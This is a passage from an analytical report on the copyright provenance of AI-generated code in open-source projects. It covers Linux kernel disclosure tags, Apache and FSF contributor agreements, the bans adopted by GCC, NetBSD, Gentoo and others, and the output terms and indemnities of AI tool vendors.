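The August draft of the kernel's *README* made the line compulsory for agents and gave an example that identified a Claude model by its release date. In December, Sasha Levin used a colon between the agent and the model version in *README*, and that format went into the documentation. The tools were specialised programs such as Coccinelle, and contributors did not have to list ordinary ones such as compilers and editors.

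In July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed removing the model's name (*coding-assistants*, 2026). He argued that it gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". By August, the Linux kernel documentation asked only for "LLM" and, optionally, the tools.

For someone investigating provenance, the model's name was probably the most useful part of the older lines. Some models copy far more than others, so if one turned out to copy heavily, a project that used those lines could have searched for patches made with that model. After July, it could only have searched for all patches marked as AI-assisted.

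Jeff Layton wanted to remove the line, arguing that many people did not use it and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, objected in the thread *Documentation* that the line was already useful for many patches in his areas. He said he could ask anyone he suspected of leaving it out, and if they lied, "that's on them". Other maintainers in the thread said that knowing about AI use helped them decide how to review a patch and how urgently, though one of them did not need that information in a tag.

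David Hildenbrand (2026), in *Documentation*, found the disclosure line of little use. Without it, he could not tell whether the contributor had used a model, and with it, he still could not tell how they had used one. One participant in *Documentation* asked how much help should trigger disclosure, since the line would read the same for a patch that a model wrote in one attempt and for one that the contributor had carefully reviewed. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted in the discussion of Brauner's patch that at least one maintainer was removing the lines before applying patches.

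### How often contributors disclosed

The kernel's history gives a rough measure of compliance. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites an LWN count for version 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, in which 1,884 of 18,533 changesets (about 10%) carried the line.

Nobody knows how many patches should have come with a disclosure of AI use. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors now use language models. If he is right, and those contributors used a model on half of their patches, they disclosed it less than a quarter of the time. But the figure of half is arbitrary, and some uses may have been too minor to need disclosure.

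Some contributors had never heard of the rule, while others knew about it and kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit using the tools. Maintainers could do little about it. As one pointed out in *coding-assistants*, a contributor can deny using a model, and even when a patch has many of the usual signs of AI use, "there is no definite proof". Bonzini had predicted much the same for QEMU's ban, but the kernel's experience also counts against part of his argument, because the kernel allowed AI and asked only for a line of text, and apparently most people still did not provide it.

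At the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, Corbet told the other maintainers to enforce the requirement or drop it, and they agreed to drop it. Levin posted a patch the next day to remove it from the documentation. Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). By early November, the documentation no longer included the section on attribution.

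Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that the project should still set expectations about AI, even if some people would ignore them. Torvalds replied sarcastically that Pinchart should also give up compilers and write in assembly language, to prove that he understood his programs. He expected developers to understand what they submitted, whatever tools they used. This argument is reasonable for competence but not for licensing, because a model can insert somebody else's code, whereas a compiler only translates what the programmer wrote.

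The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and they suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Slashdot's headline, that developers can now submit AI-generated code without declaring it, therefore goes a bit too far. The cover letter suits reviewers, who read it when the patch arrives. But it is not normally part of the commit, so anyone who investigates the code later would have to search old mailing-list archives, as Torvalds did when he was answering SCO.

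LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, overstates the effect of the change when it claims that the GPL becomes unenforceable for Linux because nobody will be able to separate the human-written code from the AI-generated code. People wrote most of the kernel before these models existed, and they still own their work. The old line would not have reliably separated the two kinds of code either, since a patch without it could still be AI-generated. But it did flag some of the patches that an owner would need to examine before registering or enforcing a copyright, and new commits will usually lack that flag.

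### Fedora, LLVM, OpenInfra and Debian

Posch (2026) wrote in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI-assisted contributions, though she gave no count. NetBSD and Gentoo are restrictive, but several other large projects allow such contributions and hold the contributor responsible for them.

Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, approved its policy on AI-assisted contributions in October 2025. Contributors may use AI but must vouch for the quality and licence compliance of what they submit. They must disclose AI use when a significant part of the contribution is unchanged AI output.

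LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, adopted a "human in the loop" rule in early 2026. Contributors must read and review a model's output before asking others to review it, and should label substantial amounts of it. The policy also states that regenerating copyrighted material with an AI tool does not remove the copyright.

The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack, has two disclosure lines, "Generated-By" and "Assisted-By", and the choice between them depends on how much the tool contributed. This partly addresses Hildenbrand's complaint that he could not tell from a single line how someone had used a model.

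Debian, another Linux distribution, discussed a draft resolution in early 2026 that would have allowed AI-assisted contributions if contributors disclosed the use of AI and took personal responsibility for what they submitted. The discussion died down without a vote.

### When nobody in the chain knows

Maintainers have always signed off on code whose origin they could not check. In the wireless driver example, Tomas Reyes relied on Mira Holm's sign-off, and Torvalds relied on Reyes's. If a company later claimed to own the code, Torvalds could ask Reyes, who could ask Holm, and she would know whether she had copied it.

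If Holm had used a model, the chain of sign-offs would look the same. Reyes could sign under the same clause, with as much reason to trust Holm. But when the company's question reached Holm, she might have no answer, and asking the model would not help. The first signer usually knows more about the code's origin than anyone after her, but if she used a model, she may know little more than they do.

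This difference is easy to exaggerate. Human contributors sometimes lie, forget where they learned something, or misunderstand their employment contracts, and a maintainer who receives a patch from a stranger can't rule out any of these. A careful contributor who uses a model for a small fix may well pose less risk than a careless one who pastes code from the web.

Her sign-off would still identify someone who could withdraw the patch and help find others made the same way. Having her name on the code would also give her a reason to take care. But as evidence of provenance, the sign-off is only as good as the checks behind it. She could give Reyes a useful answer if she had saved her prompts and session log, searched for matching code and avoided asking the model to imitate a particular program. If she had just read the code and run the tests, her sign-off would show only that she was willing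 to take the blame.

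## Contributor licence agreements and copyright assignment

Projects that want a contract instead of the lighter DCO usually choose one of two kinds. In a contributor licence agreement (CLA), contributors keep their copyright but license the code to the project and make promises about its origin. In a copyright assignment, they transfer ownership to the project's legal body. Both shift some provenance risk to the contributor, who breaks the contract if the code turns out to belong to someone else, but neither binds the code's real owner, and nor does a DCO sign-off.

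### The Apache agreement

The Apache Software Foundation (ASF), an American non-profit that hosts hundreds of projects, wrote a CLA that many companies have adapted. The foundation's *ASF Contributor Agreements* requires no separate paperwork for small contributions, because the Apache licence covers them. Maintainers and people who make large contributions must sign the Individual Contributor License Agreement (ICLA).

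Signers first grant two licences. The copyright licence lets the ASF, and everyone who receives its software, copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the contribution forever. The patent licence covers any patents the signer controls that the contribution would infringe, alone or combined with the project. Anyone who sues claiming that the project infringes their patents loses this licence.

In section 4, signers state that they are legally entitled to grant these licences and that any employer with rights in the code has agreed. In section 5, they promise that each contribution is "Your original creation" and that they have disclosed any third-party licence or restriction "of which you are personally aware". ARL's *SPEC Kit 340* (2014), a collection of such documents for research libraries, reprints section 5.

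As in the DCO, the allowance for ignorance covers only some of the contributor's promises. Someone who unknowingly submits a copied function has still broken the promise of originality, though not the promise to disclose.

Section 7 of the Apache Software Foundation's *Individual Contributor License Agreement* lets contributors submit other people's work separately from their own. They must identify "the complete details of its source" and any known restrictions, and mark it with the third party's name. Section 8 requires contributors to tell the foundation about anything that makes their earlier promises inaccurate. A contributor who discovers a copied function a year later therefore has to report it, which the DCO does not require.

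It is unclear how much the ASF could recover from someone who broke these promises. Under section 6, contributors provide their work "as is", without any warranty of non-infringement, which is in tension with the promise of originality. There is no well-known case of the foundation suing a contributor for breaking one of these promises.

### When an employer owns the code

The bank employee who fixed a logging library can't solve her problem by signing an ICLA, because she would be promising that the bank had agreed. The ASF offers a corporate agreement in which the company licenses the contributions it owns and authorises named employees to submit them. Someone with the power to bind the company has to sign it.

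Each employee still signs an ICLA, which also covers work the company does not own. The ASF recommends signing with a personal email address because the agreement isn't tied to a job. Donors of a whole existing program sign a separate software grant.

### Handing ownership to the FSF

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) goes further for the GNU packages it owns. In a 2001 copy of its contract, *Transfer of Copyright*, the developer assigns to the FSF the copyright in all past and future changes to a named program. The FSF grants back a permanent, non-exclusive right to use those changes, so a developer who writes a sorting routine for Emacs, the GNU text editor, can reuse it elsewhere.

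Owning the copyright would normally let the FSF release the code under any licence it liked. Russ Allbery answered this worry in the Debian mailing-list thread *Contributor agreements and copyright assignment* (2012) by pointing out that the contract also binds the FSF. The FSF makes promises in return for the copyright, and it would break them if it relicensed the work however it wanted.

The legal scholar Moglen explains in *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors* that a single owner can register the copyright more easily and enforce the GPL without every author's cooperation. The second point is a little too strong, since individual Linux developers have enforced the GPL in German courts over their own parts of the kernel. But a single owner avoids arguments about who wrote what, and can also change the licence terms. The FSF notes in its contributor FAQ that it can move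 a package to a newer version of the GPL even if the original release allowed only version 2.

In its older instructions, the FSF asked for a vice president or general manager to sign the employer's disclaimer, and this applied to university programmers too. In a fundraising letter, the FSF (2025) still called disclaimers "the most effective means" of preventing an employer's claim.

Small changes need no copyright papers under the GNU Project's *Legally Significant Changes*, which sets the threshold at around 15 lines of code or text. Renaming a symbol doesn't count, even in hundreds of places, but one person's small changes add up over time. The threshold is a rule of thumb and not a legal safe harbour, since the rangeCheck function that Google copied was only nine lines long.

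For anything larger, the GNU Project warns programmers who accept code without papers that they "might have to take that code out again".

GCC, the GNU compiler collection, and glibc, the GNU C library, began accepting the DCO as an alternative to copyright assignment in 2021. GNU Binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs, now also accepts either. GCC contributors can still assign their copyright. When one asked to do so in May 2026, Wielaard (2026), in *Copyright assignment*, sent him the form. Emacs still generally requires assignment for non-trivial changes, according to the GNU Project's *Copyright Assignment*. The FSF never owned the copyright in many other GNU packages, because the GNU Project's *Copyright Papers* rules allow authors to keep it and enforce the licence themselves.

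### Arguments over the paperwork

The FSF has lost contributions because of copyright assignment. GCC developers lost a patch for version 4.5 because its author could not get a disclaimer from Stanford, even though the university's policy was not to claim copyright in such work. Linux kernel developer Ted Ts'o avoided FSF projects because of assignment. But Ts'o (2025) acknowledged that the FSF had become more flexible and would now accept disclaimers, broad licences and even some contributions under the DCO.

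Residents of many countries can now complete the FSF's assignment electronically, but an employer's lawyers may still refuse to sign, or take months to decide.

A second objection is that the organisation gets rights its contributors don't. If a company collects a broad licence from every contributor, it can sell a closed version of the program while outsiders have only the public licence. The GNU Project's *When a Company Asks For Your Copyright* tells contributors that they can refuse, but that the company will then probably not use their changes.

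In 2023, HashiCorp, which had collected CLAs from contributors, moved its infrastructure tool Terraform from an open-source licence to one that restricts competitors. Contributors may trust a company's current owners, but the law firm Moorcrofts warns that new shareholders can push the company to close a project's source for short-term profit. The firm thinks non-profits, including the Free Software Foundation (FSF), need examining too.

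*Copyright Assignment and Ownership*, a chapter of Producing OSS, a handbook on running open-source projects, says most developers are willing to sign these agreements because they can always fork the last free version, meaning they copy it and continue independently. Terraform's users did this when they created OpenTofu. A fork lets development of the free version continue, but the company can still use the contributors' old work in its restricted version.

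Non-profits can limit this risk in the contract. The ASF promises in the ICLA not to use contributions in ways contrary to the public benefit or its non-profit status, and the FSF says it never sells exceptions to the GPL.

Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, argued in 2021 that critics of assignment overlook who would otherwise own the code. Employers own most paid programmers' copyrights by default, so he thinks replacing assignment with the DCO does little to help individual contributors keep their copyrights. Many of those employers also oppose enforcing copyleft licences. His argument is a good reply to people who defend the DCO as a way for authors to keep their rights, but it is less relevant to projects under permissive licences, which have little to enforce.

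Liability is harder to defend, because an unpaid contributor makes much the same promises as a company but has no legal department to check them. Code models weaken the usual justification, which is that the promises concern facts contributors already know, such as whether they wrote the code.

### Can a model's output be an original creation?

The ICLA, as reprinted by ARL, defines a "Contribution" as "any original work of authorship" that someone intentionally submits. If a model wrote a whole file from a short prompt, and no person counts as its author, the file may not be a Contribution. Read literally, the agreement's licences and promises would then not apply to it. A court would probably resist that result, since the parties plainly meant the agreement to cover whatever a contributor submits.

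The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* (August 2026) tells contributors that they must disclose third-party material and state that the rest is their own work, and that both obligations apply when they use AI. Version 1.0 opened with only the disclosure obligation.

The foundation nevertheless accepts code that a model generated "in whole or in part". The two positions are consistent if "original creation" covers any code the contributor did not copy, even if they did not type it. On this reading, a contributor can truthfully sign for a model's output only if the model did not copy it either.

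To contribute such code, a person must first make sure that the tool's terms allow it. At least one of these must also be true:

- The output would not be copyrightable even if a person had written it.
- It contains no third-party material.
- The owners of any third-party material have given permission, for instance through a compatible licence, and the contributor follows its terms.

For the second and third conditions, contributors should get "reasonable certainty" from a tool that reports similar training data or from a code scan. The ASF admits that this is not always possible, because many tools don't report such matches and scanners recognise only known open-source code. It also warns against relying on the first condition alone, since the law is unsettled.

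The Apache Software Foundation's *AI-generated code in Apache projects*, an unofficial draft, calls the risk of copied material "currently small". The E2E-SWE results make that assessment doubtful when a model is asked to rebuild an existing library.

Section 7, which covers work the contributor did not write, requires complete details of the source. Contributors usually can't find these out for a model's output, and the ASF concludes that section 7 is "not a practical route" for submitting it. Contributors also can't disclose a third-party licence they don't know about, so if the model copied a GPL function without its notice, an honest contributor will report nothing under section 5 and reviewers will have no warning.

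Section 8 becomes more useful in such a case because it requires the contributor to notify the Apache Software Foundation (ASF) if they later learn that the function came from a GPL program. The ASF provides a private legal address for this. It also recommends a "Generated-by" line with the tool's name and version.

The patent licence works much the same for AI-assisted code as for code written by a person, because it depends on which patents the contributor controls and not on who wrote the code. It offers no protection if the code infringes a third party's patent, whether a model or a person wrote it.

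### Assigning rights that may not exist

The FSF's contract transfers the "Developer's copyright" in the changes. If a contributor writes half of a 200-line patch and a model writes the rest, the FSF gets the contributor's copyright in their own half and in any creative edits they made to the model's half. The contract transfers nothing for lines that nobody owns, so for those lines it does not serve its main purpose of helping the FSF enforce the GPL.

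An employer's disclaimer doesn't help if the model copied a stranger's function, because it removes only the employer's claim.

The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a separate organisation from the FSF, advises developers in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) to design the structure of their programs themselves and to keep some record of their own work. That record would also help the FSF show what copyright it had acquired by assignment.

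In a few countries, AI-generated code may carry rights that can be transferred. The FSFE notes that Ukraine has created a right in computer-generated output, separate from copyright, which can belong to the developer or lawful user of the program that generated it. An assignment that mentions only copyright might not cover this right.

### GNU's interim bans

The GNU Project was slow to take a common position on LLM-generated code. In March 2025, a participant in the Emacs thread *LLM-generated code in minuet-ai.el* (2025) wrote that the project had no coherent policy and that some people wanted to "flee such code like the fire". Later that year, the FSF's licensing manager put the subject on the agenda of *Licensing Birds of a Feather* (2025), a meeting for toolchain developers at the GNU Tools Cauldron.

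Individual projects then acted on their own. GCC's steering committee approved a working group in April 2026, according to GCC (2026). In June, while the group was still drafting, Carlos O'Donell suggested a temporary ban, and Siddhesh Poyarekar supported a ban like the one in Binutils. He thought an exception for tests would not be a big problem, because GCC had long copied tests from bug reports without much regard for who owned them. Myers (2026) asked what a ban would mean for people who use a model to translate their comments into English.

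The committee announced GCC's *AI Policy* on 29 July. The project declines any "legally significant" contribution that includes or derives from model output. Maintainers may accept smaller changes, and tests of any size, if the commit message has an "Assisted-by" line. Contributors may also use models for research, debugging and translation. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

GNU Binutils also refuses generated patches, citing their unclear copyright status, but makes no exception for tests. It does allow trivial generated changes and encourages contributors to label them, so that labelling will already be routine if the project ever accepts larger ones.

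"Legally significant" refers to the 15-line threshold, according to the blog post *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026). GNU wrote that rule to decide when it needed a contributor's signature, and GCC now uses it to decide which code to refuse. The rule works rather well for mechanical edits. It allows a model to rename a symbol throughout the compiler, which is close to the exception Bonzini wanted at QEMU. It works less well as a measure of copying, since a model could reproduce a distinctive ten-line function or write 300 lines that resemble no existing code. Because a person's small changes add up, a contributor who keeps sending five-line fixes from a model should eventually reach the limit, if someone tracks the total.

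Emacs maintainers are refusing model-written code as a precaution until the GNU Project decides, according to an answer from their mailing list in *What is the policy/attitude towards LLM contributions in GNU Emacs?* The blog post *Human fear in Emacs* describes a 92-line performance patch that the maintainers rejected after its author disclosed that a model had drafted it. He had reviewed, changed and tested the code and accepted legal responsibility for it. The post complains that nobody would have known if he had kept quiet.

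That is true, and experience in the kernel project suggests that many people do keep quiet. But the maintainers had a reason to refuse the patch. Emacs relies on copyright assignment, and the author's willingness to take responsibility did not show how much of the 92 lines he could assign.

### What the vendors' terms give the user

A contributor also has a contract with the company that supplies the model. The Apache Software Foundation has drafted advice on reading these contracts. Its *Generative AI Tool Terms* tells contributors to check who owns the output, whether it carries any restrictions, whether later recipients have any obligations to the vendor, and whether these terms vary by plan or feature.

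The Apache Software Foundation applied this test to dozens of tools in August 2026. In the public terms for ordinary plans of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it found no restriction on ordinary generated code that would prevent a contribution. The exceptions are easy to miss:

| Tool or model | Problem for a contributor |
|---|---|
| Vercel v0, free plan | Personal or non-commercial use only |
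| Windsurf | Limits on purpose and on competing products apply to the output |
| Codestral 22B | Licence forbids production use of the model, so generating project code breaches it |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B version | Research and evaluation only, though five other sizes have the Apache licence |

The Apache Software Foundation's *Checking a Generative AI Tool's Terms of Use* tells people to check the exact plan, model and feature they used. Open-source coding clients often connect to a model the user chooses, and the client's licence does not cover that model's output.

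When a vendor says that the user owns the output, it gives up any rights it might have had itself, but it can't give away rights in GPL code that someone else wrote. The "user" may also be an employer. Under the terms for Claude on Google's Vertex AI, for example, the customer owns the output. A programmer who uses a company account for a weekend project may therefore need the company's permission to contribute the code, as she would for code written at work.

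### Who gets an indemnity

Some vendors also promise to defend customers against copyright claims and pay the resulting costs. Most introduced these indemnities in 2023 and 2024, and they revise their contracts often, so customers have to check the version that governs their account.

In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend paying commercial customers of its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot, if they used the built-in guardrails and filters. OpenAI's "Copyright Shield", announced that November, covered ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform. Anthropic's commercial terms of January 2024 covered customers' paid use of its services and the resulting output. None of these promises covered free accounts or ordinary personal subscriptions. The Apache Software Foundation notes that the Pro plan of Amazon Q Developer has an indemnity, but mentions none for the free plan.

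Even a paying customer may lose the protection. Anthropic's 2024 terms excluded claims arising from the customer's changes to the output, from combining it with other material, or from uses that the customer should have known were infringing. Contributors routinely edit a model's code and add it to an existing program. The customer would still have a good argument for coverage if the claim concerned a copied function that nobody had changed, but the vendor could dispute coverage if the contributor had reworked the function to fit the project.

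If the contributor in the calendar example had generated his 40 lines with a free account, no one would have an indemnity. If he had used his employer's business account, the vendor might defend the employer, and perhaps him if he was acting for it. The maintainer, the Linux distribution and the display company would still not be covered, because none of them was the vendor's customer for that output. The display company might have its own contract with the same vendor, but that would cover code its staff generated, not code they downloaded.

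People who run an open-weight model on their own computers usually have nobody to indemnify them. Several such models pass the ASF's test of output terms because they are released under the MIT or Apache licence, but neither licence includes an indemnity.

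## Excluding contributors who have seen restricted code

Certificates and contracts depend on what contributors say about the code they submit. Wine's developers also want to know what contributors have read. Wine lets people run Windows programs on Linux and similar systems by supplying its own versions of the libraries those programs call. Its developers must match the behaviour of Microsoft's code without copying it, so they turn away programmers who have seen that code.

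### Wine's rule

Wine's developer FAQ bars anyone who has seen Windows source code from contributing, whether the code was stolen, obtained under a non-disclosure agreement, or produced by disassembly (turning a finished program back into readable instructions). Wine's *Submitting Patches* warns people who have studied the source that their patches "probably won't be accepted", even if they never signed an agreement. The concern is therefore copyright as well as confidentiality.

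For years this practice was mostly unwritten. Part of the Windows 2000 source code leaked in 2004, and in August 2007 the programmer Dmitry Morovkov asked Wine's mailing list where contributors who had seen Windows code stood legally. Keane (2007), in *Legal issues for contribution code into Wine*, thought that someone who had seen the leaked networking code could safely work on other parts of Wine, but added that he was not a lawyer. Morovkov took this to mean that seeing the code was fine if the person did not copy it or refer to it. Alexandre Julliard, who leads Wine, replied the next day that it was not fine: "We can't afford to take any risks in that area."

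There is one exception, for three add-on components, ATL, MFC and msvcrt. Microsoft included their source code with the full version of Visual Studio, its programming tool, so many Windows programmers had access to it. In the thread *Would also like to contribute to Wine* (2007), Reece Dunn, who worked for a Windows software company, declared that he had such access and promised to stay away from those components. Other participants summarised the rules as they understood them, and John Klehm turned the summary into an FAQ entry. People in Dunn's position may work on the rest of Wine if they make the same declaration.

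### Why exposure matters in court

Plaintiffs usually prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are similar. If a Wine developer had read the Windows source and then written a file-handling function that resembled Microsoft's, a jury could infer copying without the striking similarity that Microsoft would need to show if he had never seen the source. He would have to persuade the jury that he had worked independently, while a developer who had never seen the source could say that the functions look alike because they do the same job.

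A person can infringe copyright without meaning to. In 1976, a federal judge in New York held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", even though the judge thought Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously. Similarly, a programmer who promises not to copy Windows may still reproduce a routine he half remembers.

An exposure rule makes it easier to believe that similarities between two programs are innocent, though it doesn't prevent them. It would also have kept Claude Arney from working on OSCAR. The rule is a fairly small burden for Wine, because few programmers have seen the Windows source, and those who have can still contribute to almost any other open-source project. Wine also faces more danger than most projects because it reimplements the product of a very rich company. ReactOS, which is building a Windows-compatible operating system, had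 to audit its code after an allegation that some of it came from disassembled Windows files.

### NetBSD's presumption

NetBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, has an older rule against committing "tainted code". Developers who want to add code they did not write must check that its licence permits this. They must also contact the authors and confirm that nobody else wrote any of it and that the authors did not copy other code. The rule does not restrict what the authors may have read, so a programmer who has studied the GPL-licensed Linux kernel can write a NetBSD driver, provided she doesn't copy from Linux.

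In May 2024, NetBSD's developers added a paragraph about language models to this rule (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024). NetBSD presumes that code generated by language models such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Code Llama is tainted, and developers may not commit it without "prior written approval by core", the team that leads the project.

The presumption makes sense under the older rule, because a NetBSD developer normally finds out whether code was copied by asking its author, and a model's answer isn't reliable. But the guidelines give no criteria for approval, so a contributor can't tell whether core would want a scan for matching code, proof that the change was purely mechanical, or something else.

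The rule was still in force in October 2026, according to the Russian news report *NetBSD сказала ИИ-коду «нет» и собрала $120 тысяч за месяц* (Antipov, 2026). Developers may still use models for research and other supporting work. NetBSD received a record $120,282 in donations in September, more than twice the foundation's target for the whole year. The report's headline links the donations to the policy, but Antipov acknowledges that NetBSD has not established a link.

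### Gentoo's ban

Gentoo is a Linux distribution whose users often compile their own software. On 14 April 2024, its council voted to forbid any content created with the help of "Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". The vote was unanimous, according to Górny (2024), the developer who had argued for the ban.

Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) gives three grounds:

- **Copyright.** Generated material could infringe somebody's copyright. It could also weaken Gentoo's own copyright claims and with them the guarantees of copyleft licences.
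- **Quality.** Models produce plausible but meaningless content, and reviewers have to spend time finding the mistakes.
- **Ethics.** The council objected to AI companies' copyright violations, their use of energy and water, the harm to workers, and the spam and scams that models make easier.

According to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Górny accepted that models could help people who knew what they were doing, but did not trust all contributors to be that careful.

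The council said it could revisit the ban if someone made a case for a tool that raised none of these concerns. This test is much harder to meet than NetBSD's. A model with perfectly documented training data would address part of the first objection, but its supporters would still have to satisfy the council about quality and ethics.

The ban covers Gentoo's own work, not the programs it packages. Gentoo may package a video player that is entirely AI-generated, but its developers may not use a model to write the player's build script. Gentoo's users can therefore still get a lot of AI-assisted code, notably in the Linux kernel.

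Gentoo does not appear to have changed its policy. Participants in the Debian thread *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) cited it as a current ban that February, and one of the proposals on Debian's ballot that summer included some wording from Gentoo's policy.

### Who else has joined

In the same thread, Marques da Costa (2026) noted that elementary OS, another Linux distribution, also refuses AI-generated code and designs. Open Source Says No, a website that tracks such policies, listed 22 projects with bans on 11 November 2026, including the web engine Servo, the programming language Zig and the image library libvips. According to the policy text quoted on the site, QEMU still declined AI-generated content in October. The game Veloren's policy reuses NetBSD's phrase "presumed to be tainted" but offers no way to get approval.

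Many of these projects are probably more worried about their reviewers' time than about copyright. The maintainers of a list of add-ons for Claude banned AI-assisted submissions because they were getting too many. NLnet (2026), a foundation that funds open-source work, gave a similar reason in October when it limited its grantees to "read-only" use of language models in development. It had received an "avalanche" of immature proposals, and said it was not making a general point about quality, ethics or security.

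In July, members of the code-hosting site Codeberg voted by 358 to 144 to prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, roughly those that people create by prompting a model and accepting what it writes. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) explained the decision partly by the cost of the technology and its threat to free software as a whole. Antipov (2026) reported in *Программисты объявили войну искусственному интеллекту. Даже его код теперь под запретом* that the developers of AlpineBSD, a new operating system, are leaving out software connected with generative models.

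Debian, the largest project to vote on a ban, rejected it. Its discussion early in the year ended without a vote, but its developers reopened the question in July and voted on eight proposals in August, as Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records. The strictest proposal would have added a ban to Debian's founding principles, a change that required a three-to-one majority. It lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, and holds every contribution to the same legal and technical standards. Voters preferred it to the ban by 287 to 115.

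Not all BSD systems have followed NetBSD. Antipov says that OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, has opposed accepting AI-generated code because nobody can reliably establish its author or pass on a valid licence. Antipov also says that FreeBSD's developers have debated the question for more than a year without reaching a decision.

### Is a model like someone who has seen the source?

Wine excludes people who have read the Windows source because they would be writing a replacement for the same software. Its rule doesn't stop them from working on a photo editor or a compiler elsewhere. A court might treat training a code model as access to the code in its training data, which probably includes photo editors, compilers and most other kinds of public software. A project that applied Wine's rule to a model would therefore have to exclude it from nearly everything.

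Wine may be one of the projects for which AI training data contains less of the relevant restricted code, since Microsoft keeps most of the Windows source secret. But leaked copies have circulated online for years, and a contributor usually can't find out whether the training data includes one.

Most of the code that models learn from also differs from the Windows source in that anybody may read it. The best argument against NetBSD's presumption is that open-source projects don't normally exclude people for reading GPL code, even if the project's own licence is permissive. Programmers learn by reading other people's programs, and projects judge them by whether they copied.

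Judge Alsup used a version of this argument in *Bartz*, where he compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works with very little effort. His objection concerned markets, but scale matters for provenance too. A programmer has read a small fraction of all public code, whereas developers can train a model on millions of repositories, and thousands of people can then use it to write patches.

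Models can also reproduce text with a precision that few people can match. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) recounts how, in 2021, the programmer Armin Ronacher got Copilot to reproduce the famous fast inverse square root function from the game Quake, comments included. Quake's code is under the GPL. A single famous function is weak evidence, since many projects have copied it. The near-complete overlaps that Ding and colleagues found are more worrying, because people don't rebuild whole programs that closely from memory.

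The reply about exact recall is right, but it doesn't justify treating all model output alike. Other models in the same tests copied far less, and most patches are very different from rebuilding a known program. Wine's exception for ATL and MFC suggests a narrower rule. A project could prohibit the use of models on components that have a well-known counterpart under an incompatible licence, and allow it elsewhere. For example, the maintainers of an MIT-licensed database might reject a generated replacement for a GPL compression library but accept a generated fix to their own query code.

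This would be harder to apply than Wine's exception, which names three components. Maintainers would have to know which counterparts exist, and a model could still copy an obscure function they had never heard of. But it would apply the restriction where the measured risk is highest.

### Models trained on permissively licensed code

A model whose developers left restricted code out of its training data may be the closest equivalent to a contributor who has never seen that code. Two datasets show how far developers have got in excluding it.

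The creators of The Stack v2, a large collection of source code, used it to train the StarCoder2 models. According to Hanmongkolchai, they limited the training data to code with a permissive licence or no known licence. This seems to reduce copyleft copying, since Xu and colleagues found no copyleft matches for StarCoder2. But unlicensed code comes with no permission, so a project that reproduces it may be worse off than one that reproduces GPL code, which it could at least use under the GPL. Owners can ask to have their code removed from The Stack, but this takes time and does not change existing versions.

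The Common Pile, released in 2025, is stricter. For code, it uses the permissively licensed part of The Stack v2, among other sources. Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on it.

Even a strict filter can admit restricted code if the licence label is wrong. The Common Pile paper warns about "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under the wrong licence. In the calendar example, once the maintainer had merged the 40 lines, they sat in an MIT-licensed repository, and a dataset builder who read the licence file would have included them as permissive code. The GPL program's author could have checked that her own repository was absent from the dataset and still found her function in a model's output.

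Nobody seems to have measured how much laundered code these datasets contain. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that potentially unlicensed copying between projects is very common. Copied files can look permissively licensed whenever the receiving project has a permissive licence. Dataset builders can catch some of these copies by looking for identical files in older projects, but they are much more likely to miss a single function pasted into a new file.

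Even if the labels were correct, the project would still have to keep copyright notices. If Comma reproduced a BSD-licensed sorting routine without its notice, a project that merged the routine would breach the licence. The maintainers could add the notice and keep the code, which is much easier than fixing a mistake with GPL code, but they would first have to discover where the routine came from. A model trained only on public-domain code would avoid the problem, but in July 2025 Hanmongkolchai knew of none that worked reasonably well.

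Quality is the other obstacle. Hanmongkolchai tested several models on CanItEdit, a set of 105 Python editing tasks, and generated 20 answers per task. The table shows the share of answers that passed all the tests.

| Model | Detailed instructions | Brief instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 53.6% |
| StarCoder2 Instruct | 35.1% | 26.0% |
| Comma | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Comma, guided by Gemini's comments | 21.2% | 17.1% |

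The comparison is a little unfair to Comma, which is small and has not been trained to follow instructions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is well out of date, so a contributor who gave up a current model for Comma would lose even more than the comparison suggests.

For the last row, Hanmongkolchai had Gemini annotate the code with instructions, which Comma then carried out. He borrowed the idea from clean-room rewriting. The method more than doubled Comma's score, but it reintroduced a model with undisclosed training data, and that model's detailed instructions could carry over someone's protected structure. He did not claim that the result would be legally distinct.

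### How far a ban can be enforced

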